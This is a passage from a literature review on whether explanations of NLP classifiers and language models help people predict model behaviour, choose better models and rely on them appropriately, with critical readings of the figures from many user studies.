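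Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that avoids these problems and that later studies followed. Participants first studied examples without explanations and predicted the model's output for new ones. They then studied the examples again with explanations and made a second round of predictions. They had no explanations while predicting, so an explanation could not reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal measured how much each person improved between the two rounds and balanced the model's correct and incorrect predictions. In a second test, called counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input with its prediction and explanation and then predicted the output for an altered version.

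"Evaluating Explainable AI: Which Algorithmic Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?" (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict models of tabular data, and explanations from a prototype model helped in the counterfactual test, where people predict the model's output after the input is changed. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. This is the most direct evidence against relying on ratings, because the same experiment measured both the ratings and how well people predicted the model.

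Rajagopal and colleagues also ran a small forward simulation, in which three judges predicted SELFEXPLAIN's output for 16 sentences. The sample had equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions for each label. The judges' ability to predict the output improved by an average of 22% when they had the explanation. If this means percentage points, that is three or four more sentences per judge. The balanced sample is a strength, but part of the gain may come from phrases in the explanation that give away the label.

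The ECO-Concept study was larger, with 24 participants and 20 texts from each of two datasets. Participants first classified the texts without help. They then received one method's explanation, predicted the model's output and rated their confidence. In the table, Cockatiel and Concept-SHAP are post-hoc methods that extract concepts from a trained classifier, and ProtoTEx is a prototype classifier.

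| Explanation | Beer reviews, accuracy | Beer reviews, confidence | AG News, accuracy | AG News, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.808 | 4.52 | 0.708 | 4.44 |
| Cockatiel | 0.967 | 4.13 | 0.833 | 4.50 |
| Concept-SHAP | 0.833 | 4.22 | 0.783 | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.950 | 4.28 | 0.783 | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 0.983 | 4.45 | 0.867 | 4.55 |

ECO-Concept's explanations raised people's accuracy at predicting the model's output by 17.5 percentage points on beer reviews and 15.9 on news. Sun and colleagues had chosen texts on which each model was 80% to 90% accurate, so a person who always gave the correct label would have matched the model at most 90% of the time. People scored 98.3% on beer reviews, so they must also have predicted most of the model's mistakes.

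It is less clear that participants understood those mistakes. The explanation displayed how much each concept contributed to each possible label, and ECO-Concept predicts the label with the largest total, so participants could read off the answer by comparing the bars. This is a fair demonstration that the display matches the model, which a post-hoc method can't guarantee, but it doesn't show that anyone could predict the label of a new review before seeing its concept scores. Each participant also judged the same texts twice, so the second reading may account for part of the improvement.

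ECO-Concept's advantage over post-hoc explanations is small. Three people judged each text, giving 60 predictions per method and dataset. With ECO-Concept's explanations, people made 59 correct predictions on beer reviews and 52 on news, compared with 58 and 50 with Cockatiel's. People's confidence barely followed their accuracy. On beer reviews, they were much more accurate with ECO-Concept's explanations than with none, but slightly less confident. On news, Concept-SHAP made them slightly more accurate but much less confident.

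Counterfactual simulation would be a better test of interpretable architectures, because it measures what they are supposed to provide. With a linear classifier on words, a person can replace "cold" with "warm" and calculate the new score from the weights. With a concept bottleneck, the person can calculate the effect of changing the food score, but not how a change in wording would affect that score. Neither Rajagopal and colleagues nor the ECO-Concept team ran such a test.

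### Choosing the better of two models

Another way to test for warranted trust is to show people explanations from a better model and a weaker one, and see whether they prefer the better one. *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (Sydorova, Poerner and Roth, 2019) adapted this design from research on images. Its two models filled in a missing name in a sentence, using facts from a database and a collection of texts. The better model had an F1 of 40, and the weaker one, trained for less time, had 23.

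Both models gave the same answer to each question, so participants couldn't judge them by their answers. Participants saw the five facts that mattered most to each model, according to one explanation method, and rated which list better explained the answer. The 25 participants (students, researchers and IT professionals) completed 600 tasks. Sydorova and colleagues gave 1 point for definitely preferring the better model's list, 0.75 for rather preferring it, 0.5 for "difficult to say", and 0.25 or 0 for preferring the other list. An average above 0.5 means that participants leaned towards the better model's list.

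| Explanation method | Chose better model | Difficult to say | Chose weaker model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 19.5% | 31.0% | 49.5% | 0.386 |
| LIME | 23.5% | 47.5% | 29.0% | 0.476 |
| Input perturbation | 16.5% | 73.0% | 10.5% | 0.524 |

Attention weights are part of the model's own computation, whereas the other two methods are post hoc. Input perturbation removes one fact at a time and measures the change in the answer's score. Attention weights did worst, and they led people to prefer the weaker model two and a half times as often as the better one. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, any trust these explanations produced was unwarranted.

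The result for input perturbation is only slightly encouraging. In 120 of its 200 tasks, both models had the same five facts, so participants had no basis for choosing between them. Its lead over LIME was also not statistically significant. Another weakness is that the question asked people which list explained the answer better, rather than which model they expected to be more accurate. A model might reach more correct answers through database entries that are hard to read, and participants did complain about such entries. Unlike rating studies, the design has a right answer, but the question still invited people to judge plausibility.

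### Automated substitutes for participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for automated tests that give the same results. Sydorova and colleagues built one by mixing the real facts for each question with false ones, which they made by swapping the names in facts about another question. This produced sentences such as "This year Herod divided Wall Street into four kingdoms". If the model still answered correctly, it had presumably used a real fact, so a good explanation method should rank a real fact highest. Input perturbation did so 97% of the time, LIME 85% and average attention weights 78%.

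The human study produced the same order, which Sydorova and colleagues take as support for the automated test. The support is modest, because two random rankings of three methods agree one time in six. The two tests also measure different things, since the automated one uses false facts to test faithfulness, while the participants judged which facts made the better explanation.

A more general approach is to train a simulator, a model that does the participant's task. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), the simulator receives the same information a person would, including the explanation, and learns to answer the same question, such as what the explained model will output. If it can't learn to do this, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. The paper reports that such simulators could identify which explanations would help people in three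 kinds of task, including forward simulation.

Simulators are better at ruling out useless explanations than at proving that one is useful, because they can learn any regular pattern. For example, a simulator could learn that a selector picks "the" to signal negative and "was" to signal positive, a code that would baffle a human participant.

Language models don't need this training, and researchers already use them widely as judges. ECO-Concept uses two of them to describe its concepts and highlight matching words. Sun and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with the results, and the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were between 4.1 and 4.7 on all seven datasets. But agreeing with a description is easier than arriving at it independently, as Guide Labs had its participants do. Guide Labs cites its own human study to support using Mistral to rate how well a concept's name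 fits the tokens the concept promotes. That support is indirect, because people rated the names against words from the training text, not the tokens that Steerling-8B promotes.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether language models can replace human participants. They adapted five published studies and had 14 models, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic, play the participants. The models had to rank the explanations in the same order as people did, but not reproduce their exact scores. Agreement was measured as a correlation, where 1 means an identical ranking, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

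| What people did in the original study | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Rated their interest in a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learned to predict blood alcohol levels | 0.71 |
| Classified census records with advice from a model | 0.67 |
| Improved a medical model by changing its training data | 0.57 |
| Rated plans for getting a refused loan approved | 0.51 |

The average across the five studies was 0.65. Kenny and colleagues explain why a ranking can survive even if the scores are wrong. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. The order of two explanations is certain to stay the same if

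$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

In the blood alcohol study, people were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations, which show what change would have altered the result. They were right 61.4% of the time after explanations of causes and 59.0% in the control group. Suppose a language model took the participants' place and scored 20 points higher than they did with either explanation and 23 points higher without one. Counterfactual explanations would still beat the control, by 83.6% to 82.0%, but explanations of causes would fall below it, at 81.4%. Language models are therefore least reliable as substitutes for people when the explanations differ little in their effect on people, which is often when a researcher most needs to know which is better.

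The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three has an even chance of a positive correlation. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the blood alcohol ranking exactly, compared with the two or three expected by chance. However, the models did a different task from the people, because Kenny and colleagues replaced the data with invented variables after suspecting that the models had already learned the formula for blood alcohol. Average correlations ranged from 0.88 for GPT-5 mini to 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Opus 4.8 matched people's rankings exactly in two of the five studies but had a correlation of −0.5 in the study on improving a medical model.

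For NLP, the evidence is weakest on text classification. The study with census records also had people classify short biographies, but the language models did so well on these without help that explanations could improve their answers very little. Kenny and colleagues left this version out of their main results and advise extra caution with text classification. The same problem would affect a forward simulation with reviews. A strong language model reads a review better than many of the classifiers it would have to predict, so an explanation may not mislead or help it as it would a person. Of the five studies, the blood alcohol study is the closest to forward simulation. None of the five tested an interpretable text classifier.

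Some researchers leave out the participant's task and calculate a single quality score. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, scored the explanations that six small language models wrote for medical questions. They combined plausibility $P$ and faithfulness $F$ in the same way that the F1 score combines precision and recall:

$$\text{LExT}=\frac{2PF}{P+F}$$

A model needs both high plausibility and high faithfulness to get a high LExT score. On a set of cases about pain treatment, Google's Gemma had the highest plausibility, 0.79, but its faithfulness was 0.23, so its LExT score was 0.36. On questions about medical research, its faithfulness was 0.65 and its LExT score was 0.69.

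The formula is sensible, but its inputs are doubtful. Half of the plausibility score is consistency, which is 1 minus the variance in how closely repeated explanations resemble an expert's. Similarities between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so consistency cannot fall below 0.75, and every model scored above 0.96. A model that repeated the same useless sentence would get a consistency of 1. The other half depends on similarity to the expert's text. The basic similarity measure gave even a blank explanation 0.31, so Shailya and colleagues adjusted it to reward shared medical terms.

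The faithfulness score has similar problems. One part rewards a model for changing its answer after reading an explanation for the opposite answer. A model that agrees with anything it reads would do well, whatever the reason for its first answer. Another part rewards a model for answering "unknown" when important words are missing, and Shailya and colleagues note that Meditron scored well because it tended to answer "unknown" by default. Their main results don't compare the scores with human ratings, so it is unclear whether a doctor would find an explanation with a LExT of 0.69 more convincing or useful than one with 0.36.

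## Studies of how people rely on explained models, and surveys of what they want

Forward simulation, in which people predict a classifier's output, can't show whether an explanation leads to better decisions, because a person may predict the output without knowing whether it is correct. Decision experiments test this directly by asking people to judge cases, such as whether a hotel review is genuine. One group works alone, another also gets a model's answer, and a third gets the answer with an explanation. The researchers compare how many cases each group judges correctly.

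### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) distinguishes reliance, an action that researchers can observe, from trust, an attitude that may lead to it.

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly and there are only two labels, so overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one.

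| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 | 72 + 8 = 80 |
| Answer and explanation | 78 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 96 | 78 + 2 = 80 |
| Fully appropriate reliance | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 80 + 20 = 100 |

The explanation makes people agree with the model more often, but accuracy stays at 80% because they follow six more right answers and six more wrong ones. If the model is wrong on $W$ cases, and people follow $F_r$ of its right answers and $F_w$ of its wrong ones, then

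$$\text{correct decisions}=F_r+(W-F_w)$$

An explanation improves accuracy only if it increases $F_r$ more than it increases $F_w$. If the model is accurate, an explanation can do this just by persuading people to accept more of the model's answers, because most of those answers will be right. A fair test therefore also compares the group's accuracy with that of the model alone.

People may also agree with a wrong answer because they would have made the same mistake anyway. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes a solution that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Participants first judge each case alone, then see the model's answer and decide again. The researchers report how often people correct a mistake after seeing a right answer, and how often they keep a correct judgement after seeing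 a wrong one.

### Experiments with post-hoc explanations

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. In earlier studies, explanations had brought people's accuracy closer to the model's, but the model alone was still more accurate. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which their model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

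All the assisted groups saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or a researcher, and for the law questions it was a short written argument. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted label reached 88%. On all three tasks, people with the model's help did better than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results.

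When the model was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and law questions, but about five points more accurate on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes on book reviews and so learned to rely on it less. They also tried highlighting evidence for both labels, either always or only when the model's confidence was low, and replacing LIME's highlights with ones made by a researcher. Neither change improved accuracy significantly.

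People can usually judge reviews without help, so reviews are an easy test. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues checked 53 datasets used in research on explanations and found only 17 suitable for studying reliance. Many of the others contained short texts that people already classify well. Only four of the 17 also involved a serious risk and had no quality problems.

They used one of these four to test people who worked in legal roles. Participants had to decide whether a claim followed from a confidentiality agreement, contradicted it or was not mentioned in it. Those who saw the model's answer and confidence, and got feedback after each decision, were right on 84.2% of the cases that the model got right and 26.9% of those it got wrong. In a group that also saw highlighted words, the figures were 87.0% and 14.8%. This looks like the pattern in the worked example, but the model made few mistakes.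 The 26.9% and 14.8% would fit 7 of 26 cases and 4 of 27, so chance could explain the drop. All the groups did worse than the model alone.

Examples can also encourage over-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people followed more wrong recommendations when explanations contained examples, although the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. This may be a concern for prototype classifiers.

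### Experiments with explanations that language models write

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants could not easily check themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person saw four right and four wrong answers. The reasoning trace was the text the model produced before answering. In the table below, the acceptance rate for wrong answers is calculated from the other two columns.

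| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures only partly support this. The full reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points but of wrong answers by only about two, and it led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers, which matters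 if accepting a wrong answer is more harmful than rejecting a right one. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so the difference between 53.8% and 60.4% is about 13 judgements.

Making explanations more conversational may increase over-reliance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided on loan applications using tabular data. Some could explore several post-hoc explanations in a dashboard, while others could ask for them in a chat. Both groups relied too much on the model, and a chat powered by a language model made this worse. The researchers suspect that being able to ask questions gave people the illusion that they understood the system deeply.

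In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance*, 77 people did three tasks with a language model whose responses contained planted errors. Those who relied on the model less tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently after checking its response, while those who relied on it more kept returning to its responses. A researcher who measured only how long people spent on an explanation could find it hard to distinguish this repeated returning from careful reading.

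### Experiments with interpretable text models

Few decision experiments have used a text model with a built-in explanation. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues list only eight earlier decision studies on explanations for any kind of NLP model. The experiments with interpretable models mostly use linear classifiers and highlight the words with the largest weights.

Bansal and colleagues ran a pilot study using logistic regression on beer reviews, with three groups of 50 people. Highlighting the most influential words for the predicted label slightly improved people's accuracy when the classifier was right and reduced it when the classifier was wrong, with no significant overall change. People over-relied on the classifier even though the highlights reflected its actual weights.

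Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used a task much harder for people. Participants had to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from reviews by people who had only imagined a stay. A linear classifier on words was 87% accurate. Each group below had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each.

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
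| Review only | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar training reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting words raised accuracy by more than ten points over the label alone, which looks like strong support for built-in explanations. However, people who saw the highlights followed the model on 78.7% of reviews. Someone who followed it on a random 78.7% would be right 71.2% of the time:

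$$0.787\times0.87+0.213\times0.13\approx0.712$$

The participants did only about one point better than that. By the earlier formula, they followed about 79% of the model's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. The highlights therefore helped mainly by persuading people to follow a model that was much better than they were. Highlighting random words also increased agreement, to 73.4%. Telling people the model's accuracy helped at least as much as the real highlights.

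*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used the same task to compare an interpretable linear classifier, which was 86.3% accurate, with BERT, an opaque model that was 90.9% accurate. For each review, participants saw the ten most important words according to the linear classifier's weights, LIME applied to BERT, or BERT's attention weights, but not the predicted label. The 480 participants were most accurate with the linear classifier's words, less accurate with LIME's and least accurate with those from the attention weights, even though the linear classifier itself was 4.6 points less accurate than BERT.

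This supports using interpretable models when people must make the decision themselves. But the best group, which had also studied ten explained examples beforehand, was only about 70% accurate, well below either model alone. The result for attention is partly due to the display. Highlights from the linear classifier and LIME used one colour for words suggesting "genuine" and another for words suggesting "deceptive", while attention highlights used a single colour because attention weights have no direction. In a separate experiment with the linear classifier, two-colour highlights helped people significantly more than one-colour ones.

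*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested a more modern design, a concept bottleneck model. In the first study, 363 people judged whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The researchers chose the emails so that each person saw eight that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong.

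People were 76% accurate alone, 81% with the label and 83% with the label and concepts, though the last two figures are not significantly different. Accuracy was also 83% when people could edit the concepts and see the new prediction. On the emails the model got wrong, however, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The overall figures imply that both groups were right on roughly 87% of the other emails, so the concepts did not make people much more likely to reject correct answers.

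This is the best evidence so far that an interpretable text model can help people rely on it more appropriately, not just agree with it more often. The evidence is still limited, because each group saw only about 180 wrong predictions. The difference between groups is therefore about 24 judgements, and it only just reached statistical significance. No group saw a post-hoc explanation, so the study can't show that built-in concepts work better than LIME would.

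From this study and a second one with photographs of sparrows, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks help more than a bare label only when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people interact with the model. The last condition is hard to interpret, because people who choose to edit concepts may be more careful than those who don't.

### The average effect across experiments

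A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, on text, images and other data. They measured differences in Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

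$$g\approx\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{s}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

People with AI help did better than people alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g=-0.23$). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. The relative ability of people and AI mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone ($g=0.46$), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance ($g=-0.54$).

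One study in the analysis used the same design to test a task where the AI was more accurate than people and a task where people were more accurate than the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate and people were 55% accurate, but people with AI help reached only 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was also 73% accurate and people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

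Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated this analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. As before, people with AI help did better than people alone ($g=0.53$) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g=-0.35$). This time, the gain over people alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation. That does not establish that explanations improve judgement, because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Explanations that only persuaded people to follow the AI more often would also produce this gain if the AI was usually better than the people, as it was in Lai and Tan's experiment.

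The update also found better results when people and AI divided the work. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimated the effect on checking contracts if the model handed people only the cases it would get wrong. People would need 14 hours instead of 123, and the combined F1 would be 92.6, about 14 points higher than in the best group where people decided every case. But their best system for choosing these cases found only 30% of the model's mistakes, and highlighted words did not improve the systems tested with them. The hybrid design in which a linear classifier handles clear-cut texts has a similar problem, because it must recognise which texts are difficult.

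### What users say they want

Surveys usually find that people like explanations. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), participants rated their trust in models that recommended whether to approve loans. The average rose from 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one. The study had only 15 participants across four kinds of display, so each average comes from about four people. Participants were also more willing to accept the weaker of two models if they could follow or question its reasoning, which is a risk if the reasoning is wrong.

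Larger experiments measured accuracy as well as opinions. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 70% of people judging beer reviews found the AI useful when it showed highlights made by a researcher and adapted them to its confidence, compared with 57% when it showed its confidence alone. The two groups were about equally accurate. Lai and colleagues found that as many as 90% of participants considered one tutorial useful, but it did not lead to better judgements than tutorials that people liked less. In Palod and colleagues' study, people rated full reasoning traces and summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, yet the full traces tied for the most correct judgements.

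Users' requests can still help designers. In Lai and colleagues' interviews, all 12 people who saw highlighted examples were confused about why certain words counted as signs of deception. "Chicago" was one of these words, probably because people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city rather than specific places nearby. The classifier's weight for "Chicago" fully describes how the word affects the score, but it doesn't explain why the word is informative. A designer who learns of this confusion can add a sentence giving the reason, which a more faithful explanation of the classifier would not provide.

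Surveys of what people want are less informative about how much accuracy they would give up, because almost anyone will say they want an explanation that seems to have no drawback. A better question would specify how many more labels would be wrong and who would be affected by the errors. A bank employee who has to justify a refusal may accept a less accurate model that a loan applicant would reject, or the reverse. Even the answers to such a question would show only what people are willing to accept, not whether they would make better decisions with the explanation.

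Calderon and Reichart found that nearly half of the papers on NLP interpretability from outside the field used explanations in ordinary language, and that people who don't develop NLP models were less interested in a model's internal components. This is a reason to expect such people to be more interested in concept names or written reasons than in the circuits of sparse transformers. But a count of papers shows what researchers choose to study, which may differ from what doctors, judges or content moderators use at work.

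The decision experiments have a similar limit. Vaccaro and colleagues caution in their 2024 analysis that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. Bogani and colleagues' participants judged ten emails for a small payment and never learned whether they were right. A moderator who handles hundreds of posts a day might stop reading the concept scores after a week, or learn which ones are unreliable. To find out, researchers would have to record over several months how often staff override the model and how often they are right.
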